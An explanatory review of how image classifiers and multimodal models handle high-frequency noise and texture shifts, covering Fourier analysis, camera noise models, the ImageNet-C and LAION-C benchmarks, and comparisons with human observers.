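# Robustness of Image Classifiers to High-Frequency Noise and Texture Shifts

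## Pixels, spatial frequencies, noise and texture

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "teapot" or "airplane". Classifiers that label ordinary photographs well can fail when a picture contains fine grain, even if a person can still easily name the object. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, documented an early case in a commercial product. On 7 April 2017 they gave Google's image-labelling service a photograph of a teapot, and the top label was "Teapot". They then set 10% of the colour values, picked at random, to their minimum or maximum, which scattered coloured dots across the picture. The teapot was still easy to see, but the top label changed to "Biology". An image of an airplane with 20% of its values replaced was labelled "Bird".

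One study raised the noise in 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images, in steps of five percentage points until the classifier's labels were completely different from the original ones. This took 14.25% noise on average, and 35% was enough for every picture. Smaller errors may well start at lower noise levels, since the study recorded only the level at which all the labels had changed.

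Newer models can fail in much the same way. *What do your logits know?* (2026) gives an example in which vision-language models were asked whether a computer-drawn scene contains a grey sphere. Qwen3-VL-8B switched from "Yes" to "No" at fairly low noise, while Llama-3.2-11B answered "Yes" at every level up to the maximum. The example uses only one picture, and Llama's steady answer is hard to interpret because a model that says "Yes" regardless of the picture would give the same result.

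### How researchers train and test a classifier

A colour photograph is an array of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue). Most file formats store each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, holds 150,528 numbers. The classifier turns them into one score per category using millions of adjustable parameters. During training, an algorithm runs labelled images through the classifier, measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, researchers fix the parameters and test the classifier on new images. Its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly.

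Most of the networks in this literature are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. Convolutional networks slide small grids of weights across the image, so they can detect the same local pattern at every position, and later layers combine these patterns over wider areas. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, is the common baseline. Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and use an operation called attention to mix information between all patches, starting in the first layer.

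Tolerance to noise does not divide neatly between convolutional networks and transformers. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) reports that strong Gaussian noise caused 42.0 errors per class for the convolutional network ResNet-50 and 24.1 for the transformer ViT-B/16, but the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-V2 was close to the transformer at 26.8. Convolutional networks also differed from each other in *uTHCD-C* (2026), a test on handwritten Tamil characters. ConvNeXt scored 97.82% on clean characters and 97.81% on noisy ones, while RegNet, another convolutional network, fell from 97.73% to 68.35%. The transformer Swin kept 97.57% under noise. The clean scores of ConvNeXt and RegNet, less than a tenth of a point apart, did not predict the 29-point gap between them on noisy images.

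The usual way to test an image classifier is to collect one pool of images and split it at random into a training set and a test set. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* that these networks have enough capacity to memorise their training data completely, so only unseen images can show that a network has learned something general. Accuracy on a randomly drawn test set is a fair estimate of accuracy on further draws from the same pool. It does not estimate accuracy on out-of-distribution images, which are unlike the training data, because the random split excludes them by design.

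*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers perhaps the simplest explanation of this fragility, which is that training does not reward robustness. Any pattern that predicts the label throughout the dataset raises the score on both the training and test sets. The paper cites an experiment with handwritten digits in which the position of a single pixel encoded the label. A network could do very well by using that pixel alone, and did poorly once the experimenters removed it.

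Natural photographs contain less obvious regularities of this sort, and noise can wipe them out fairly suddenly. The plant-disease classifier in *AgroVisNet* (2026) labels 99.57% of clean images correctly. Additive noise lowers its accuracy only to 97.11% at the second of five strengths, but to 67.33% at the third and 20.16% at the fifth. The errors are not always random. Geirhos and colleagues found that ResNet-152, a large convolutional network, answered "bottle" for nearly every image with strong noise, whatever the image contained.

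### Images as sums of waves

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness varies across an image. A clear sky or a plain wall changes slowly and has low spatial frequency, while grain, hair and printed text change within a few pixels and have high spatial frequency. The tool for separating them is the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of gratings, that is, of smooth wave-like stripes with different spacings and directions. In the form that MIT's *2D Fourier Transforms 1* (2025) teaches, the transform of an image *f* with *N*<sub>x</sub> columns and *N*<sub>y</sub> rows is

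$$F[k_x,k_y]=\frac{1}{N_xN_y}\sum_{n_x=0}^{N_x-1}\sum_{n_y=0}^{N_y-1}f[n_x,n_y]\,e^{-j2\pi\left(\frac{k_xn_x}{N_x}+\frac{k_yn_y}{N_y}\right)}$$

Here *k*<sub>x</sub> and *k*<sub>y</sub> count how many full waves fit across the width and the height, and *j* is the square root of −1. The size of the complex number *F* gives the strength of a grating, and its angle (the phase) gives the position of the stripes. *F*[0,0] is the average brightness. One can do the sum first along every row and then down every column of the result.

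A four-by-four-pixel image in which every row is 0, 1, 2, 3 is a smooth ramp from dark to light, with an average of 1.5. Along each row, the wave with one cycle has strength 0.71. It appears twice, at *k*<sub>x</sub> = 1 and *k*<sub>x</sub> = 3, because on four pixels three cycles to the right are the same as one to the left. The wave with two cycles, which flips at every pixel and is the finest that four pixels can hold, has strength 0.5. The rows are identical, so the image has no vertical component. Energy is strength squared, so the slow wave has energy 1.0 (0.5 from each appearance) and the fast one 0.25, which puts 80% of the variation at the lowest frequency. The other 20% comes from the border, because the transform treats the image as if copies of it lay side by side, and the ramp drops abruptly from 3 to 0 between copies.

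A checkerboard of 0s and 3s also has an average of 1.5. All its variation, an energy of 2.25, is in the single grating with two cycles in each direction, at *F*[2,2].

A filter removes some of the gratings in this list. Yin and colleagues define a low-pass filter as one that keeps the components within a square around the lowest frequency, sets all others to zero and transforms the result back into pixels. A high-pass filter instead keeps the components within a square around the highest frequency. If a low-pass filter removes the two-cycle waves from the examples above, each row of the ramp becomes 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, which still runs from dark to light. The same filter turns the checkerboard a uniform grey.

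### Why noise wins at high frequencies

Photographs are much more like the ramp. Neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface under the same light, so their values are close and slow waves carry most of the energy. Simoncelli (2005), in *Statistical Modeling of Photographic Images*, describes this pattern as a power law in which the energy at frequency *f* is roughly proportional to 1/*f*<sup>γ</sup>. The exponent γ is near two, so doubling the frequency divides the energy by about four. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) measured an exponent of 2.0 ± 0.1 on patches of a natural scene, but only towards the low frequencies. At the highest frequencies, the curve depended on optical blur and processing in the camera.

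Gaussian noise behaves quite differently. If every pixel receives its own independent random value, no spacing or direction is special, and the noise has the same expected energy at each frequency. Suppose that image and noise are equally strong at 20 cycles per image width. At 2 cycles the image is then a hundred times stronger than the noise. At 40 cycles the noise is four times stronger, and at 100 cycles it is 25 times stronger. Simoncelli's formula for removing noise makes use of exactly this ratio. It multiplies each component of the noisy image by

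$$\frac{A/f^{\gamma}}{A/f^{\gamma}+\sigma_n^2}$$

where *A* sets the overall strength of the image and σ<sub>n</sub>² is the variance of the noise. In the example the formula keeps 99% of the component at 2 cycles, 20% at 40 cycles and about 4% at 100.

There are also more fine gratings than coarse ones. A low-pass square half as wide as the whole spectrum contains a quarter of the components, and so a quarter of the noise energy. In *Denoising Images with Natural Scene Statistics*, Kothapalli and Olshausen (2026) add mild Gaussian noise to a portrait of Einstein. The medium and low frequencies look much as before, while the high ones look clearly corrupted. When researchers call Gaussian noise "high-frequency", they mean high relative to photographs, as Yin and colleagues say explicitly. The noise is also present at low frequencies, where the stronger image signal masks it.

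Kothapalli and Olshausen rebuild an image one grating at a time, strongest first. After about 150 gratings, each further one is too faint to see on its own, but the picture still needs these fine components for its detail. A classifier may well depend on them too, and noise swamps them first.

### Four kinds of noise and where they arise

Classifier tests mostly use simulated noise because experimenters can add a known amount to a labeled image. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, included Gaussian, shot and impulse noise in ImageNet-C, the standard set of artificially corrupted test photographs, and supplied speckle noise as an extra. *ConwayNet* (2026) gives the formulas for the first three. Each formula acts separately on every value *x* between 0 and 1, then clips the result to that range.

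**Gaussian noise** adds to each pixel a random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It models a camera's read noise, which arises when the electronics convert the collected charge to a voltage and read it out. The amount of read noise does not depend on the scene's brightness, so it matters most in dim light, where the signal is weak and the camera amplifies signal and noise together.

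**Shot noise** arises because photons arrive at random moments, so two equal exposures of the same grey wall usually collect different numbers of them. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. With a mean of 1,000 photons, the standard deviation is about 32, or 3% of the mean; with a mean of 10, it is about 3, or 32%. For a pixel of value *x*, the simulation draws a count *k* with mean *cx* and returns *k*/*c*, so a smaller *c* means fewer photons and more noise. For a mid-grey pixel, the standard deviation is 0.09 at *c* = 60 and 0.41 at *c* = 3. Konnik and Welsh (2014), in *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors*, accept a Gaussian approximation in bright light, above roughly 1,000 photons.

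**Impulse noise**, or salt-and-pepper noise, leaves most values unchanged and replaces the remaining fraction *c*, half with 0 and half with 1. The teapot example uses this noise. Its causes include bit errors in storage or transmission and faulty sensor pixels. Konnik and Welsh describe "dark spikes", pixels that generate far more charge than their neighbours when no light falls on them.

**Speckle noise** grows with the brightness of the pixel, usually because the simulation multiplies a Gaussian random number by the pixel's value, *x*, before adding it. The closest equivalent in an ordinary camera is the variation in sensitivity between pixels, which Konnik and Welsh put at 1 to 2% of the signal. Unlike simulated speckle, this pattern stays the same from one photograph to the next.

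Noise in real cameras is more complicated than any of these formulas. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) models sensor noise as the sum of shot noise, read noise, rounding error and banding, in which all pixels in a row share the same random offset. Banding varies only from row to row, so its spectrum is uneven, unlike that of Gaussian noise. In very dim light, the average error is also nonzero, because a small error in the sensor's black level is amplified a hundred times or more and gives dark areas a colour cast. Testing a classifier with simulated Gaussian noise therefore covers only one component of camera noise.

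### How long is a noise vector?

Papers report the strength of noise either as the standard deviation σ per value or as the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If the noise has *n* values, each square averages σ², so the sum is about *n*σ² and the typical length is σ√*n*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 38.8. Images in CIFAR-10, a common test collection, are 32 by 32 pixels and have 3,072 values. For these, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a length of 5.54 at the same σ.

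With so many pixel values, random variations nearly cancel out in the length of the noise vector. At σ = 0.1, the length varies by only about 0.07 from one sample to the next, whatever the size of the image. Clipping to the permitted range shortens the vector a little. Readers need the image size to interpret a length and the pixel scale to interpret σ. For example, the Tamil character test uses σ = 30 on a scale from 0 to 255, which equals about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

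### Texture is not the same thing as high frequency

Texture is the pattern of a surface, such as fur, bark or brickwork. More exactly, it consists of local statistics, meaning properties of small patches that stay roughly the same across the surface. Shape is the arrangement of outlines and parts. The distinction between texture and shape only partly matches the one between high and low frequencies.

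If a zebra fills a picture 224 pixels wide and shows eight pairs of stripes, the stripes repeat eight times across the image, out of a possible 112, so they are a low-frequency texture. If the camera moves back until the zebra is 28 pixels wide, the same stripes repeat every 3.5 pixels, equivalent to 64 cycles across the image. The texture is the same, but its frequency is eight times higher. Shape can also depend on high frequencies. A low-pass filter blurs the zebra's sharp outline because slow waves alone cannot add up to a sudden step.

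The transform also records phase, which energy does not capture. Simoncelli notes that scrambling an image's phases while keeping the strength of every grating completely destroys its appearance. Images generated at random with the right energy at each frequency look like clouds. Outlines exist because many gratings line up at the same place.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) provides evidence that the distinction between texture and high-frequency content matters in practice. On tasks where texture determines the label, ResNet-50 relied on low-frequency cues, and even the mildest fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, cut accuracy by as much as 70%. Removing the low-frequency components improved accuracy on foggy images by up to 40%. If texture were only fine detail, fog should have reduced accuracy much less. An experiment that filters frequencies therefore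 cannot by itself measure shape bias, the tendency to follow shape when shape and texture conflict.

### Corruptions, adversarial perturbations and texture shifts

A corruption is a change to an image that leaves its correct label the same and that nobody designed to fool a particular model, such as grain from a camera sensor in a dim room. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure robustness to corruptions as a classifier's average accuracy over randomly drawn images and corruptions.

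An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make a particular model err, so robustness to it is measured by the worst case among changes up to a permitted length. The worst case can be much worse than the average. Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, a change with a typical length of 31.4, and the model labelled only 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". A deliberate search found an image with the same wrong label at a distance of 0.189, about 166 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy. Spread evenly over the image, that distance changes each pixel value by roughly an eighth of one brightness step. Random noise can be so much longer and still rarely cause this error because it is spread over more than a hundred thousand directions, and its component along any one of them is only about σ.

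The noise on the teapot is a corruption, because Hosseini and colleagues drew it at random and used only the labels the model returned to decide how much to add. They describe it as an attack because a person could use it to get a forbidden image past a filter.

A texture shift is a change in surface pattern or local statistics between training and use, while the objects and their labels stay the same. Style transfer can produce one deliberately by redrawing a photograph with the surface patterns of a painting. A cat, for example, keeps its outline and its label, but brushstrokes replace its fur. This adds no random noise, and the new surface may be smoother than the original. In real-world images, corruption and texture shift can occur together, because snow or heavy compression corrupts an image and also distorts its textures.

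## Benchmarks of corrupted images and comparisons with people

To measure how often noise causes errors, researchers alter thousands of labelled photographs by known amounts and count the classifier's mistakes. Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four convolutional networks this way on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of the 1,000 categories. They measured the effects of blur, Gaussian noise, low contrast and two kinds of file compression separately.

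Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most. Noise with a standard deviation of 90 on a 0–255 scale (about 0.35 on a 0–1 scale) pushed average accuracy below 20%. JPEG compression made little difference until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100. As noise increased, the two deeper networks (VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) lost accuracy more slowly than the two shallower ones.

Dodge and Karam also compared the responses inside VGG-16 to clean, noisy and blurred versions of a cat photograph. Noise activated many filters in the first layer, which respond to fine detail. Blur hardly changed the first layer's responses, but this small change grew through the network, and the responses in the last convolutional layer were quite different from those to the clean picture.

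The 2016 paper states that people still recognise images easily at a noise level of 90, but it includes no measurements of people. Dodge and Karam (2017) provided such measurements in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* by asking 15 people online to distinguish ten dog breeds. Each person first looked through 250 example photographs and could consult them again while answering. On clean images, their average accuracy was 92.9%.

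Each test picture was first shown at its strongest distortion. A correct answer also counted as correct at all weaker levels, while after a wrong answer the picture was shown again later with milder distortion. This order kept people from relying on their memory of the clean picture, but it also inflated scores from guessing. A person guessing at random among ten breeds would score about 41% at the mildest noise level instead of 10%, because they would have had five tries by then. The networks went through the same procedure, so the comparison with people is still fair, but the absolute scores are hard to compare with those of other studies.

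People clearly outperformed all three networks under both noise and blur. Fine-tuning the networks (training them further) on noisy or blurred pictures narrowed the gap but did not close it. However, the fine-tuning used only 250 photographs, and people could take as long as they liked, typically about six seconds for a clean picture. The gap might have been smaller if the networks had had more training data and the people less time.

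### People and networks under the same noise

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) limited the time people had to view and classify each picture. A picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern in the same spot for another 200. The person had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or bottle, so guessing would score 6.25%. The short exposure and the noise pattern limit feedback between areas of the brain, to match the networks, which process each picture in a single pass without feedback.

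The experimenters turned the pictures grey, reduced their contrast to 30%, and then added uniform noise, a random number between −*w* and *w* for each pixel, where *w* is the noise width. The lower contrast makes the noise more harmful than its width suggests. At *w* = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.058, but relative to the picture's contrast it is as strong as noise with a standard deviation of about 0.19 on a full-contrast picture.

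| | No noise | Noise width 0.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 5.4 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 45.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 47.7 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 50.7 |

On images without noise, VGG-16 was over nine points more accurate than the people tested. With a modest amount of noise, at a width of 0.1, the people were 31 points more accurate than VGG-16.

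Geirhos and colleagues extended the design to 12 distortions and 82,880 trials in their 2018 study, which also found that ResNet-152 labelled noisy pictures "bottle". People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better at low contrast, and much better under uniform noise, blur and rotation. As the pictures got worse, people's answers stayed spread over the 16 categories, while the networks' answers became concentrated in a few.

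Only five or six people took part in most of these experiments. All were students, and one was an author of the paper. Each completed more than a thousand trials per experiment, so each person's curve is precise, but the study gives little evidence of how much people in general differ. But the gap under noise is so large that a different sample of people is unlikely to remove it.

### Training on one noise and testing on another

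Geirhos and colleagues then trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on pictures with a single type of distortion. Each copy beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on. This result goes further than Dodge and Karam's fine-tuning, probably because the training set was far larger. The result also means that noisy pictures still contain enough information for a convolutional network to label them.

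The ability to classify images with one type of noise did not carry over to other types. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. Two other networks were trained on eight kinds of image, with one type of noise left out. They did well on everything they had trained on but scored only 11 to 14% on the missing noise, compared with above 70% for a network trained directly on it.

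Uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise look much alike to people, although Geirhos and colleagues compared them only informally and did not collect human data on salt-and-pepper noise. But uniform noise shifts every pixel a little, while salt-and-pepper noise leaves many pixels unchanged and pushes the rest to an extreme value. A network can learn to cope with one type without learning anything general about noise. The result covers one architecture and one training recipe, so it does not prove that noise training never transfers. It does mean that good accuracy under one type of noise is weak evidence about accuracy under another, and that a useful test needs many types.

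### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C as such a test. They started from the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet and wrote a program for each of 15 corruptions:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

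Each program has five severities, from barely visible to nearly destructive. This gives 75 altered copies of every photograph, or 3.75 million images in total. Some corruptions also vary at random within a severity, so no two pictures have the same fog. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture in the Gaussian noise set also has slight compression damage.

Under the benchmark's rules, a classifier may train on ordinary ImageNet pictures and other data, but it should not train on the 15 test corruptions, and researchers who do this must disclose it. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, one per group, for tuning a method before the test.

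To score a classifier, one first measures its error rate *E*<sub>clean</sub> on the unaltered photographs, and then its error rate *E*<sub>*s,c*</sub> for each corruption *c* at each severity *s*. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the benchmark divides the result by the errors of AlexNet, an early convolutional network from 2012. The corruption error (CE) is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

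The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any picture. The relative version therefore subtracts the clean error first, so that only the additional errors count:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

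With Gaussian noise, for example, AlexNet mislabels 88.6% of images, averaged over the five severities, and ResNet-50 mislabels about 70.9%. ResNet-50's corruption error is therefore 70.9 / 88.6, or 80%. On clean images, the error rates are 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50. Noise thus adds 45.1 points of error for AlexNet and 47.0 for ResNet-50, which gives ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 47.0 / 45.1, or 104%. ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet under noise, but its error rate rises slightly more from its clean level.

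### What the relative measure hides

The same pattern holds across the benchmark. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%, while the relative mCE rose from 100% to 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself barely changed and that most of the apparent progress came from better clean accuracy.

This conclusion depends heavily on subtraction. The same Gaussian noise results, written as accuracies, allow a different reading:

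| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy under Gaussian noise | 11.4% | 29.1% |
| Points lost | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 20% | 38% |

ResNet-50 labels two and a half times as many noisy pictures correctly as AlexNet and keeps nearly twice the share of its clean accuracy. It looks no more robust on the relative measure because AlexNet had less accuracy to lose and was already close to the lowest possible accuracy. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer to every picture loses no accuracy under noise and gets a perfect relative score.

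The average also combines opposite trends. ResNet-50's relative error is 62% for brightness and 79% for fog, a clear improvement on AlexNet, but 132% for JPEG compression and 146% for elastic stretching. It is between 104% and 107% for all three kinds of noise, so "barely changed" is a fair description for noise but not for most of the other corruptions.

Dividing by AlexNet's accuracy losses also distorts the relative score. AlexNet lost 17.2 points under JPEG compression and 45.1 under Gaussian noise, so one extra point of error under compression raises the score 2.6 times as much as one under noise. Comparisons between two classifiers should therefore include raw accuracies as well as the ratios.

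The flat trend also ended soon after ResNet. DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, has a clean error of 25.6%, slightly higher than ResNet-50's, but a relative mCE of 92.8%. ResNeXt-101, a large network with many parallel branches in each layer, reached 80.1%. A change in architecture can therefore improve robustness without a matching gain in clean accuracy.

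Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured stability with a companion test, ImageNet-P, which applies much weaker changes and counts how often the label flips, whether or not it was right. With faint Gaussian noise, AlexNet's label differed from its label for the clean picture 23.7% of the time, compared with about 14% for ResNet-50. By this measure, ResNet-50 was considerably more robust than AlexNet, at least to noise too faint to obscure the object.

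### The case against ImageNet-C for web-trained models

ImageNet-C tests generalisation only if the corruptions are new to the classifier. That was a reasonable assumption for networks trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs, but many later models learn from huge, largely unfiltered collections of web images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that these collections already contain blurred, grainy and heavily compressed pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect training on similar damage rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar damage. Deliberately adding altered images to the training set creates a related problem if they resemble the test images.

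Li and colleagues support the argument in three ways. They searched LAION-400M, a web collection of about 400 million captioned images, for the names of the corruptions and easily found matching examples. They also found that modern models have similar, high scores on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C. Finally, they compared image statistics using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images lie in the features of a trained network. The distance from the web images was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own new benchmark.

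The search shows that such pictures exist, but not how common they are or whether they include the most severe noise. High scores are equally consistent with familiarity and real generalisation. The distance measure is more independent, although it relies on the features of one network. Together, the evidence makes familiarity likely but does not show how much of the improvement on ImageNet-C it explains.

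### Six artificial distortions

The new benchmark, LAION-C, uses distortions that should be rare even on the web. Each has five strengths:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of a grid with a small photograph of a similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts blocks of the picture sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- **Vertical Lines** redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- **Geometric Shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and the like.
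- **Stickers** scatters 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs over it.
- **Luminance Checkerboard** makes neighbouring squares of a grid alternately lighter and darker.

Li and colleagues applied these distortions to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories and tested 58 models. One of them, ViT-H, is a large vision transformer trained on two billion web images and then on ImageNet. It labelled 99.8% of the clean pictures correctly but only 24.6% of those with Stickers. The 24.6% figure is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by strength averages about 45% for the same distortion, but with either figure, the model's accuracy on clean pictures did not predict the drop.

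To test whether the distortions simply destroy the picture, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, while its accuracy on clean images fell only to 99.2%. At the strongest setting of Vertical Lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%.

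Most pictures therefore still contained enough information to find the label. That information was not necessarily about the object, since the fine-tuned model may have learned to use the background or traces that a person would ignore. The control shows that the task is possible, but not that a model should be able to solve it without special training.

### The best models catch up with people

Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory, each viewing 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, more than ten times as long as in the 2018 study, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The distortion stayed the same for 300 pictures at a time, which works out to roughly six people per distortion.

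| Accuracy | Average person | Best person | Best model | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 18.8% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 80.1% | 23.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 7.0% |
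| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 19.9% |

The best models match the best people on the first three distortions and easily outperform them on the other three. EVA, a very large vision transformer, scores highest overall, at 67.5%. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe scores 19.9%, despite 81.2% accuracy on clean images from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. People still handle unfamiliar distortions better than this kind of network, as older work found, but no longer better than the strongest models.

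The models' largest leads over people, however, may not come from recognizing the object. Geometric Shapes hides 62% of the object at its weakest setting and 93% at its strongest, and Stickers hides between 66% and 92%. With so little of the object visible, a model can still score well by using the background, for example by answering "boat" when there is water around the edges. Li and colleagues think this probably happens. A guess based on the scene would fail if the same object appeared somewhere unusual.

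EVA's training to fill in hidden parts of images may also have helped, since Stickers and Geometric Shapes both hide parts of images. If so, these distortions were more familiar to EVA than they were supposed to be. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because BEiT-v2, another transformer that learned from partly hidden images, scored 43.8% on Stickers and just 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%, both above the average person and just below the best person. Newer models have superseded these general-purpose models from 2024, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

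### Agreement in errors

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on the same pictures or on completely different ones. Li and colleagues measure this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose a person is right on 50% of the pictures and a model on 60%. By chance they would both be right on 30% and both wrong on 20%, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.5. If they agree on 65%, κ is (0.65 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.3. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance.

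On LAION-C, no model family's agreement with people about which pictures are difficult exceeded roughly 0.45. Earlier work had found about the same range for older models, so the large rise in accuracy brought hardly any more agreement. In 2017, Dodge and Karam similarly found little correlation between the wrong breeds that people chose and those that networks chose.

The study has no ceiling for this number because it collected only one human answer per picture, so nobody can calculate how well two people would have agreed on the same distortions. Two people might also score well below 1, especially where both are mostly guessing. Still, the low values mean that a person who finds a picture easy cannot assume the model will get it right, and the model may well succeed where the person sees only clutter.

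### Artificial distortions and field conditions

Li and colleagues accept that no camera produces a mosaic of tiny photographs, and treat the distortions as stand-ins for unexpected inputs a classifier may meet. The reasoning is sound within limits. If every realistic kind of damage is already in the training data, only an unrealistic kind can test how a model handles something new.

Many users, though, only need to know whether a classifier can handle a particular kind of corruption. The operator of a night-time camera, for example, needs it to work with sensor noise, whether it learned to do so from noisy web images or through some more general ability. For that purpose, familiarity with the corruption is an advantage, and ImageNet-C remains more relevant than LAION-C. LAION-C is more relevant to the risk of problems that no one has anticipated.

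The way Li and colleagues chose the distortions also limits what the scores mean. They began with a larger pool, kept the distortions that were hard enough for models, and set the top strength so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would perform at chance. An average of 50% on LAION-C therefore depends as much on the chosen settings as on the model. Comparisons between models are more informative than absolute scores, and the benchmark is large enough that a three-point difference is statistically reliable.

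Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the two benchmarks gave similar but not identical rankings, with a Kendall correlation of 0.66. Leaving ties aside, about five in six pairs of models came out in the same order on both tests, which suggests some general ability to cope with damaged images. For the other pairs, a buyer's choice would depend on which test they used. Neither ranking comes with a check against accuracy on real field images, so it is still unclear whether either benchmark can substitute for field data.

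### Newer multimodal models on degraded images

Multimodal models accept both images and text, so tests usually ask them questions about a picture instead of requesting one label. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) asked ten commercially hosted models questions about computer-drawn scenes and added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 15, 25 and 40 on a scale up to 255. At the highest noise level, scores fell from 64.1% to 64.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 50.8% to 49.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 62.4% to 56.2% for Claude Opus 5, the largest loss of the ten.

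These losses are far smaller than those of the convolutional networks of 2016, but the tests are not equivalent. Drawn scenes have clean edges and few textures, and a noise level of 40 is less than half the level at which Dodge and Karam's networks dropped below 20%. Some of the questions can also be answered without much use of the image. On the same benchmark without noise, four models scored within 13 points of the result of always giving the most common answer, so they had little benefit from the image for noise to remove.

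Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, deal with this problem directly. They test each model without the image as well, and call the difference between its accuracy with and without the image its visual gain. The loss under a corruption then becomes a share of this gain:

$$\text{relative corruption error}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{corrupted accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{accuracy without the image}}$$

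Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model, scored 90.2% on MMBench, a question set that relies fairly heavily on images, and 42.0% without the images, so the images added 48.2 points. The most damaging corruption lowered the score by 30.2 points, or 63% of that gain. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, the images added only 11.4 points. The most damaging corruption there lowered the score by 9.0 points, a smaller drop but a larger share (79%) of the gain.

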